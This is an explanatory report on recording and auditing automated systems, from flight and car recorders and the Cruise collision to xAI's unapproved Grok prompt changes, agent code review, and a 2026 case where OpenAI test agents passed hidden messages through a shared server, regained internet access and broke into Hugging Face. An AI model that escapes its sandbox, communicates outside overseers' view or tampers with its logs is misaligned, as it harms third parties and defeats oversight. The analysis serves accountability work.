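After a serious air accident, an independent agency collects the flight recorders, reads them and publishes its findings, so the airline does not control what investigators learn from them. Carmakers and robotics researchers have adopted similar recorders but have had more trouble adopting aviation's rules about who may read them.

### What makes flight recorders useful

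Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. The cockpit voice recorder stores radio calls, the pilots' conversation and other sounds in the cockpit.

According to the NTSB's guide, the data recorder on a newly built US airliner must store at least 88 measurements. Regulators can fix this list in advance because airliners obey the same physics and pilots fly them with a known set of controls. The voice recorder is less selective, so it can preserve evidence nobody thought to list. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that investigators can work out engine speed from the recorded noise and the time of an event from a click.

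Each device's memory sits in an armoured case built to withstand a crash, a fuel fire and deep water. In the United States, the NTSB normally takes charge of it after an accident. The NTSB does not fly or regulate aircraft, and it can recommend changes but cannot fine anyone.

The law also limits the use of recordings to assign blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. The FAA may not use a cockpit voice recording to impose a civil penalty or take away a pilot's licence. US law generally bars the NTSB from releasing the audio, although the board can publish relevant parts of a transcript. It also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots accept cockpit voice recorders partly because of these limits.

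### The lost recording of flight 1282

The voice recorder on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 kept only the last two hours of sound. Such a recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power and overwrites its oldest audio once its memory is full. A severe crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the recording. After a safe landing, the recorder keeps running until someone switches it off, so it can overwrite the audio of an incident.

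Nobody pulled the circuit breaker for the Alaska Airlines 737's cockpit voice recorder that night. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said a maintenance team went to fetch the recorder only at about the two-hour mark (Cyprus Mail, *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder*, 2024).

The audio would have helped investigators understand the difficulties the crew faced in the emergency, as Homendy told the Associated Press (2024). That could have improved training or cockpit procedures. The audio would not have revealed who left out the bolts at the factory months earlier.

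The NTSB asked for 25-hour recorders in 2018, after an Air Canada jet nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco. The jet came down to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's managers understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation. Investigators could not hear what the crew thought they were lined up with, or whether they sounded tired. The NTSB listed 14 cases of overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and counted at least 14 more by January 2024.

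The United States now requires 25 hours, in stages:

| Aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | When the 25-hour rule applies |
|---|---|
| Airliners, and other large passenger aircraft with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| The same types, already in service | By 16 May 2030 |
| Aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with up to 29 seats, outside scheduled airline service | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
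| Lighter aircraft outside scheduled airline service | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |

An airliner built in 2023, like the one used for flight 1282, can therefore keep a two-hour recorder until 2030. Europe has required 25-hour recorders on new heavy aircraft since 2021.

Congress set the 2030 deadline, and the FAA left refitting existing aircraft out of its own rule because of the cost. A 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft. At $25,000 each, replacing the recorders on the 23,273 aircraft that the FAA counted in the current fleet would cost about $582 million.

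Pilots and their unions objected to the longer recordings. Some feared that crews would speak less openly, and others that an inquiry into one flight would expose conversations from earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA replied that the ban on using recordings to impose penalties applies regardless of their length, and that nobody had reported the agency misusing a recording. But the ban does not bind airlines, and the FAA has no control over what a recorder's owner does with the contents after the agency returns it. The FAA told pilots to raise that concern with their employers.

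### What cars record

Many cars already have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules, set minimum standards for these devices in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), Chen and Hynd, of the British transport laboratory TRL, point out that these recorders typically save data only if a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

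They also do not show whether a person or a computer was driving. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It requires a separate device, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The amended text published by UNECE lists the events that the device must log:

- the driver switching the system on, or ending its control with the off switch, steering wheel, brake or accelerator;
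- the system asking the driver to take over, and why, for example because of a fault or an unfastened seat belt;
- emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures;
- the system bringing the car to a stop because the driver has not responded.

Each entry has a date, a time and, where one applies, a reason. Investigators must be able to tell which software version was running.

| Time | Entry |
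|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | System switched on |
| 14:31:05 | Takeover request: unplanned event |
| 14:31:11 | System switched off: driver turned the wheel |
| 14:31:12 | Collision detected |

The driver was in control at the moment of impact, but had been for only about a second, six seconds after the system requested a takeover. The log shows who was driving, but not who was at fault, what the car's sensors had detected, or what the "unplanned event" was. Its clock may also be wrong by up to a second either way, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres, so it would be difficult to compare the log with footage from a street camera.

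When the memory is full, the device deletes the oldest entries first, as a cockpit recorder does. The regulation sets no minimum capacity, although according to a footnote the negotiators were considering 2,500 entries, enough for about six months' use. That works out to roughly 14 entries a day. The data must survive a standard crash test, remain readable if the car loses power and be protected against tampering.

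Regulation 157 also bars the driver from switching on automated driving unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails while the system is driving, the system must normally ask the driver to take over. Boeing's production system had no similar safeguard for the door plug.

The rules on who can access the data are less settled than those on what is recorded, because the regulation leaves access to national law. A representative of the carmakers' association OICA complained at a UN meeting about the lack of common rules for retrieving data, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Some countries also wanted the device to store locations.

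Governments do not fully agree on what the data are for, either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party decided that the data's main purpose was to monitor safety and show when the system was driving, with establishing liability secondary. Chen and Hynd, advising the British government, describe how an entry showing that the system was driving would shift legal liability from the person in the car to the company behind the system. This is useful to an injured person, but it also gives the company a reason to be guarded with its data. Unlike aviation law, Regulation 157 does not restrict the use of recordings for assigning blame.

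### The new UN rules

Regulation 157 applies to vehicles in which a person is available to take over. A new UN regulation, number 185, will cover automated driving more generally, including vehicles with no driver. UN News (2026) reported in June that such vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight.

It also said the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal process is slower. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only in countries that have not opted out. The United States, Canada and China work under a different treaty, which has a companion text. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country must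 still take its own steps to adopt that text, and may decline.

Under the new rules, the DSSAD will store a list of events. A trigger such as a collision will also make it save continuous data on the vehicle's movement and what its sensors detected, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that an April correction to the draft made camera images compulsory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. Under draft advice in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data should be retrievable through a publicly standardised interface, wherever the manufacturer keeps them.

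Regulators will depend heavily on such data. Japan's representative explained, in minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety argument and its reports from the road. This suits a technology that meets highly varied traffic, but a manufacturer that reports selectively can mislead the regulator. Regulators in California encountered this problem in 2023.

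### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran into her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

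The taxi had recorded all of this. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its response, and the firm's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) includes a technical reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. A more detailed log would not have helped her, because the car already had the images and misinterpreted them.

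Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the time they met officials the next day. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let officials see it for themselves. According to Quinn Emanuel, poor internet connections probably stopped officials in several meetings from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said Cruise had not shown it that part of the video, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

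| Authority | What it was told | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Video on 3 October, contents disputed; full copy about ten days later | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that omitted the dragging; full video on 19 October | $112,500 penalty, June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Video on 3 October, and written reports that omitted the dragging | $1.5 million penalty, September 2024 |
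| US Department of Justice | Prosecuted the false report to NHTSA | $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 |

Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more than the fines, which came to about $2.1 million. Cruise halted driverless operations across the country two days after the DMV's decision, and in November 2023 it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

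Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise chose and paid the firm, which could be a reason to doubt its findings. But Cruise admitted in its agreement with prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Either way, Cruise had good traceability but poor auditability. The delay also mattered for safety because, for about three weeks, other Cruise taxis carried passengers with software that could have made the same mistake. If officials had understood the video on 3 October, they could have taken the cars off the road sooner. Even the new UN recorder would not have guaranteed that, since a complete recording is of little use to a regulator who has to watch it over a bad video link chosen by the operator.

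The financial penalties were for the reporting, not the collision. This is compatible with aviation's limits on blame, because a government can protect people from punishment based on what a recorder captured and still punish a company for concealing it.

### An "ethical black box" for robots

Six years before the collision, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record what its sensors detect and relevant parts of its internal state. Without such a record, investigators might be unable to work out why a robot had hurt someone, and nobody could fairly assign responsibility. Winfield and Jirotka also thought robots were unlikely to win public trust without one.

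The Cruise case supports their point about investigation, because Exponent could explain the taxi's behaviour only from its data. It complicates their point about trust, because Cruise had a detailed recording but lost the public's trust through the way it handled that recording.

Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues later gave more attention to the people who would use the recordings. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) sets out a draft procedure for investigating accidents with social robots, such as those that help older people at home, as rigorously as air accidents. In 2022 some of the same researchers published a draft open standard for a black box that records a robot's sensor readings, movements and control decisions. They offered it for discussion, and no law requires its use.

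Standards bodies have gone further with road vehicles. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) defines what an automated car should record about the lead-up to a crash, because without a human driver the system may be the only source of information about what happened. IEEE (2023), the engineering association, published a standard for data storage systems for automated driving (DSSADs) that also covers how different users may use the data. It was easier to start with cars than with household robots because cars already had crash recorders and approval authorities, and it was fairly clear what counted as an accident.

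### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent has no standard quantities to record, like an aircraft's altitude and airspeed, so regulators cannot write a list of 88 measurements for a system that might edit a spreadsheet in the morning and reconfigure a server in the afternoon. For agents in critical engineering systems, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) calls for traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs, versioned policies, records of changes to the agent's memory and a way for people to override it. Someone still has to decide what each kind of record should contain.

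Agents could have two records, modeled on the two cockpit recorders. The first would be a short fixed list, like the one in Regulation 157: when a run started and ended, which model version and permissions the agent had, when it asked a person for approval, and when someone stopped it. The second would be the full transcript, which, like the voice recorder, would preserve what the list left out. Agents are easier to record in one respect, because they act by sending commands, and the software that passes on those commands can copy every one. But a copy of a command does not show all its effects on someone else's computer, and an agent's written reasoning may not explain why it acted.

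Storing this material is easier than reading it. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, each with 300 tool calls of about 4 kilobytes. They would produce 1.2 terabytes a day, which a large company can afford to keep. If a person needed ten minutes to read each run, one day's output would take almost 21,000 eight-hour working days. Cars avoid this problem by saving detailed data only around a trigger, such as a collision, which sensors can detect at once. An agent that leaks a password or quietly corrupts a database may not activate any trigger. By the time someone notices, a system that keeps only recent data could have deleted the evidence, as flight 1282's recorder did.

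An agent's log has to be protected from the agent itself, which may have enough access to change or delete it, whereas a flight recorder has to survive impact and fire. The agent's operator therefore needs to store the log where the agent cannot write to it, and preferably give the latest hash to an outsider. The rule that automated driving cannot start without a working recorder would be easy to apply to agents, because software could block an agent's commands whenever logging had stopped. The operator would still have to plan for tasks that are dangerous to interrupt halfway.

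Aviation's independent investigators are harder to copy than its recorders. Laws such as the EU AI Act can require logs, but AI agents have no standing investigation body like the NTSB, which has its own specialists and the legal power to collect evidence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate self-driving vehicle incidents to reduce risk, not to assign blame. A similar body for agents would need access to transcripts containing customers' private data and companies' trade secrets, and expertise that is now concentrated in the companies it would investigate. Without such a body, outsiders usually have to rely on the operator to choose which records to release, as California's regulators did on 3 October 2023.

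## Grok's system prompt: unapproved changes to a live AI model

Three times in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had to explain why its chatbot Grok had given answers the company said it never intended. By xAI's account, someone changed the system prompt without approval in February and again in May. In July, an update to other software brought back old instructions. Each time, people on X, the social network where Grok replies to posts, pointed out the problem.

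### Why a few lines of text can change every answer

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. For each piece, it calculates how likely every possible continuation is, given all the text so far. The system prompt comes at the start of that text, so adding a sentence to it can change the probabilities of everything that follows. Users of the same version normally share one system prompt, so an edit reaches all of them as soon as the software starts sending the new text.

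Suppose a chatbot answers 50,000 posts an hour and brings up a certain political topic in 1 of every 10,000 answers, or five times an hour. If a sentence added to its system prompt raises the rate to 1 in 20, the topic comes up 2,500 times an hour.

The person who writes an instruction in a system prompt can't be sure how the model will respond to it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word. A model may apply an instruction in conversations that the person who wrote it never considered.

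Controls built for code catch few of these problems. A syntax error in code may stop the program from running, and an automated test can fail when a calculation gives the wrong number. A model will accept any sentence as a prompt, so someone has to try the new prompt on many conversations and judge the answers. Operators can also store a prompt as a setting, separate from the program. This lets staff correct a chatbot's behavior within minutes, but it also lets one person change the chatbot for everyone without a software release.

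### February and May: changes without approval

According to VentureBeat, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots in February of Grok 3's instructions, which included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, but Babuschkin did not say how long it had been live.

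He also said that the employee came from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. This explanation focuses on the employee's habits, but xAI's systems let one person change the live prompt alone.

Users could find the line because xAI did not try to keep Grok from revealing its prompt. Babuschkin defended this as a deliberate policy. If the prompt had been secret, users might have noticed that Grok was avoiding certain sources, but they would have had trouble showing why.

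The second change came in the early hours of 14 May (The Decoder, 2025). Grok began inserting false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about other subjects. When one user asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but xAI soon confirmed that someone had changed the prompt.

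In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. xAI did not name the person responsible, quote the instruction or say when the company removed it.

xAI did have a review process for prompts by then. The process "was circumvented", the company said in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night. It also began publishing its prompts.

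A review process that staff can bypass works only if they choose to follow it. If the software that installs prompts had refused any prompt without a second person's recorded approval, neither the February nor the May change could have gone live in the way xAI described. The second person might still have approved a bad instruction, but they would have had to read it first, and the record would have identified both the person who made the change and the person who approved it.

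### July: old instructions come back

xAI had already been adjusting Grok's politics that summer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Then, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code that runs before the bot produces its replies. The update added outdated instructions to what the model received, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It was live for 16 hours, until about 3 pm the next day.

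During that time Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). X deleted some of the posts several hours later. xAI said that X's users had helped it identify problems quickly and that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI had promised its round-the-clock monitoring team less than eight weeks earlier.

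The company's explanations were not entirely consistent. On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' requests. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's apology of 12 July, which blamed the updated code and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The same day, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", Maginative reported.

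All three could be partly right. An old instruction might bring out something the model had learned from its training data, and hostile users might then push it further. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same weights on the same posts with and without the old instructions, which only xAI could do.

As at Knight Capital, a new release activated old material that nobody had removed. Code review can miss this kind of failure because reviewers mainly read the lines that have changed. The outdated instructions were already in xAI's system, so a reviewer of the July update might never have seen them. A better check would examine the complete instructions just before they reach the model. Software could hash the fixed part of that text and block the release if the hash differed from the approved one.

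That check would have detected the unexpected text even if every programmer involved had acted in good faith. As with Knight's servers, a matching hash would not have shown that the approved version was safe. xAI said it had deleted the outdated code and reorganised the system, but did not say in its apology who had approved the update.

### What a published prompt shows

Since May 2025, xAI has kept Grok's prompts in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The repository includes a history of every saved change. According to xAI, it contains the prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot on X. Git, the software behind the repository, links the versions in a hash chain, so anyone with an older copy can detect if the history has been rewritten.

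In mid-July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison followed xAI's attempts to repair Grok 4, which had been giving its surname as "Hitler". xAI added an instruction telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and later added the words "even when asked" (Willison, 2025). Readers could see the wording of each attempt and compare it with Grok's behaviour.

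But in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found no trace in the repository's history of the text that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. The text included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

| What xAI might change | What a reader of the repository would see |
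|---|---|
| A line in a published prompt | The old and new wording, once xAI copies it across |
| Instructions that other code adds, as in July | Nothing, unless xAI publishes them too |
| A filter that blocks some replies before Grok posts them | Nothing |
| The model's weights | Nothing |

Copying prompts to GitHub by hand is a poor defence against the kind of unapproved change that led xAI to publish them. An employee who avoids internal review has little reason to post the new line publicly. Automatic publication would remove that choice, if the employee could not also switch it off.

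Even then, outsiders would have only xAI's word that the published text was the text in use. They can ask the chatbot to repeat its prompt, as users did in February, but the answer may be incomplete or wrong. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt. Willison later added that this might have been a display fault. When the model did produce a prompt, it might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search. He concluded that outsiders could not tell for sure. Stronger evidence would have to come from the computation itself, using the methods for proving which model produced an answer.

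Few companies publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that two of nine developers, Anthropic and xAI, did so. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral published none. The institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) had found the same two companies publishing theirs in November 2025.

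xAI had last updated its repository in December 2025. Either the company left its prompts alone for about six months or the repository had fallen behind, and a reader could not tell which.

Anthropic has published system prompts since August 2024 and has listed 25 updates across 13 models. The published prompts cover its website and mobile apps, but not the service other companies use to build products on its models. They also leave out the descriptions of the tools the model can use, which are instructions too.

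Regulators may see more than the public does. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed, although none of them publishes its prompts. A report helps regulators check what a company intended, but it won't reveal an unapproved change that an employee makes to the live prompt.

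### When AI writes the changes

xAI's promise of stricter review assumes that somebody has time to read each change. This is getting harder, because AI now writes much of the software that people are supposed to check. At Google, the share of new code that AI generates rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The company says human developers review all of it. One of its own teams found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it, after a developer working with AI agents submitted a change too large for any one reviewer to grasp, as Google Cloud describes.

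Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that some parts of AI research and development were becoming automated but humans remained involved. However, a person can be involved by telling an agent what to build without checking the result.

In public software projects, programmers propose a change through a pull request, and someone with the right permissions decides whether to merge it into the program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from other agents. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. Some maintainers may have read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures cover only the human review that a later investigator could trace.

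Projects seem to choose which changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, in projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their changes reorganising existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type. Review of agents' work was becoming more common over time. Spending less effort on reviewing tests makes sense because users never run them, but busy reviewers rely on automated tests. If agents write both the code and its tests and nobody reads the tests, a passing result means less.

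Agents' changes do not take much longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests drew more comments but were generally quicker to merge, though the differences were too small to matter much in practice. The larger burden comes from the number of changes. If agents helped a team propose three times as many changes, and each needed 11.8% more rounds, its reviewers would face about 3.4 times as many rounds as before.

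### Do reviewers stop looking?

A reviewer who has approved dozens of good changes may start approving new ones out of habit. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people over seven months of 2025. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
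|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues suspect that changes sat in a longer queue while reviewers spent less time on each one. The reviewers who became much more likely to approve changes also cut their comments the most.

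The agents may have improved, since all of them received updates that year, and better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues lean towards habit as the explanation, partly because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell between January and June while approval of agents' code rose. But one would expect the same pattern if only the agents had improved. The size of agents' changes stayed about the same, so smaller changes don't explain the trend. The study did not measure how many bad changes the reviewers let through, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot exclude a reasonable growth in trust.

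Evidence on defects comes largely from companies that sell tools for finding them, including two figures cited by Dubach. Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks and found that 45% of the code introduced a well-known type of security flaw. CodeRabbit counted 2.74 times as many security vulnerabilities in AI-written code as in human-written code. The Veracode figure doesn't show how often people would fail the same tasks, and both figures may already be out of date for the newest models. They are still a reason not to assume that rising approval reflects rising quality.

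An approval record may not show who did the work, either. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studied a financial technology start-up where agents worked through human employees' accounts. The record could show whose account had opened or approved a change, but not whether reviewers read every changed line or knew when an agent had prepared the change. That information had to come from the firm's two engineers.

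Many open-source projects now allow AI-written contributions if a person discloses the AI's role and takes responsibility for the result. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that projects with such policies have seen more disclosure and longer review discussions. With disclosure, reviewers at least know to look harder, and investigators can later identify which changes an agent wrote.

### AI reviewers

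AI can also review changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* includes 7,625 pull requests reviewed only by agents, which suggests that AI already does much of this work. An AI reviewer can read a very long change in full and has no reason to get bored after many approvals. Some evidence also indicates that agents will report misconduct by other agents. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about a quarter of 100 agents in a Google DeepMind experiment did so.

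A quarter is encouraging for a first safeguard, but far too few if there are no others. If the reviewing agent runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, it may miss the same errors, and its approval adds less than a second person's would. Using a different model should help. The project would also need to record which model reviewed the change and what instructions it had, because someone could weaken the review by editing the reviewer's prompt.

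Changes to prompts like Grok's are well suited to review by both a person and AI. A person can read a change of a few lines in full, however much code the company's agents produce that day. AI reviewers could then run the complete new prompt on thousands of sample posts and show that person the worst answers before the prompt goes live.

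## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: separate warnings nobody connected

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied some private data. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents doing unexpected things three times in the previous seven weeks. Each time, those who noticed dealt only with the immediate problem. On 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

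### Three warnings before the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for this test to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI gave the agents isolated virtual computers and intended each to work alone. But many agents fetched software from the same internal server, and agents in training runs had been leaving messages for one another there since May.

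A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August sets out what its staff noticed and when.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access | Nothing that alerted the leaders who handled the July incident | 55 |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run | Let the run continue | 23 |
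| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that the shared server had been compromised | Repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July | 15 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unidentified AI agents | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data | 4 |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual activity by internal accounts | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs | 1 |

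The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert and six days after responders found the compromised server. The earliest trace is a file that an agent wrote to that server on 20 April, 91 days before OpenAI made the connection. The report does not mention anyone noticing the file at the time.

OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records as well as its own to connect its agents to the break-in. On 17 July the two companies discussed the break-in, but neither knew that OpenAI's agents had caused it. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of OpenAI's shared server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI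 accidental attack*, reconstructs the 20 July exchange from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

### Why each warning stayed where it was

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. As far as outsiders can tell, that is a fair summary of what happened in May. OpenAI has not said which team saw the messages or whom that team told.

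Responders investigated the 27 June alert and found its source, so "missed" is less accurate for this warning. They also discovered that agents were using the shared server to pass messages. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a test of hacking ability is likely to set off security alarms, so anyone who traces an alarm to such a test has a ready explanation. That explanation was correct here, but it did not establish whether the activity was supposed to be part of the test.

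The July incident began when heavy activity by the agents brought the server down. Responders found an unauthorised account with lasting access and treated the problem as a software flaw. They preserved the old server's storage, rebuilt the server, cancelled credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. As a side effect, the rebuild wiped the agents' messages from the live server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or what it meant. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and were exchanging messages again.

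OpenAI's staff had therefore encountered the same behaviour as an oddity in training, a by-product of a security test and a broken server. OpenAI concedes that agents' actions do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Snook's idea of practical drift explains less here than it might at a factory, because OpenAI seems to have had no specific rule about such behaviour for its teams to drift from.

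A single register of incidents, searchable by system name, might have been enough to connect the warnings. A responder who looked up the shared server on 5 July would have found the June alert, and also the first sighting if the team in May had filed a note. Together they showed that agents kept finding ways to communicate and reach the internet, and that repairing one server would not stop this. OpenAI's technical report says some of the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says "should have".

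Connecting these warnings was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI picked them out afterward from everything its staff saw in those weeks, and it does not report how many other alerts they were handling. The May sighting also concerned training runs, so a responder dealing with an ExploitGym alert had no obvious reason to ask about it.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the case a major failure of security operations. OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but let them all reach a shared server with network access, which Horatau considers bad design. On this view, better separation would have prevented the break-in even if nobody had compared the warnings, just as an automatic limit would have protected Knight Capital. OpenAI responded by removing the shared server from that research environment, which gives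 this view some support. But the warnings were also evidence that the design was unsafe, and OpenAI had the first of them more than six weeks before the break-in.

### One login for many agents

Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same login credential for the shared server. This was convenient because every agent needed to fetch software and none needed special rights, but it made the server's log much less useful. As an invented example, suppose 300 agents are running and the server records these events within a minute.

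| Time | Entry with one shared login | Entry with a login for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | "reader" fetched a package | "agent-118" fetched a package |
| 14:02:31 | "reader" created a file | "agent-204" created a file |
| 14:02:48 | "reader" opened that file | "agent-077" opened that file |

With the shared login, an investigator can't tell which of the 300 agents created the file, or even that two agents were involved. The entries would look the same if one agent had saved some work and gone back to it. Separate logins would show one agent leaving a file and another reading it, which is what OpenAI's staff needed to notice. Other evidence, such as network addresses, may narrow the search, but someone has to collect it and match it up.

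A shared login also limits responders, because they can only cancel it for everyone at once. To stop a single suspicious agent, they have to find it some other way or interrupt all the work.

OpenAI stopped giving the shared login to new research jobs after 5 July. This did not solve the attribution problem, because the agents could leave their later messages without logging in. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, so a log entry under one of those accounts could point to a person who had done nothing.

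### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

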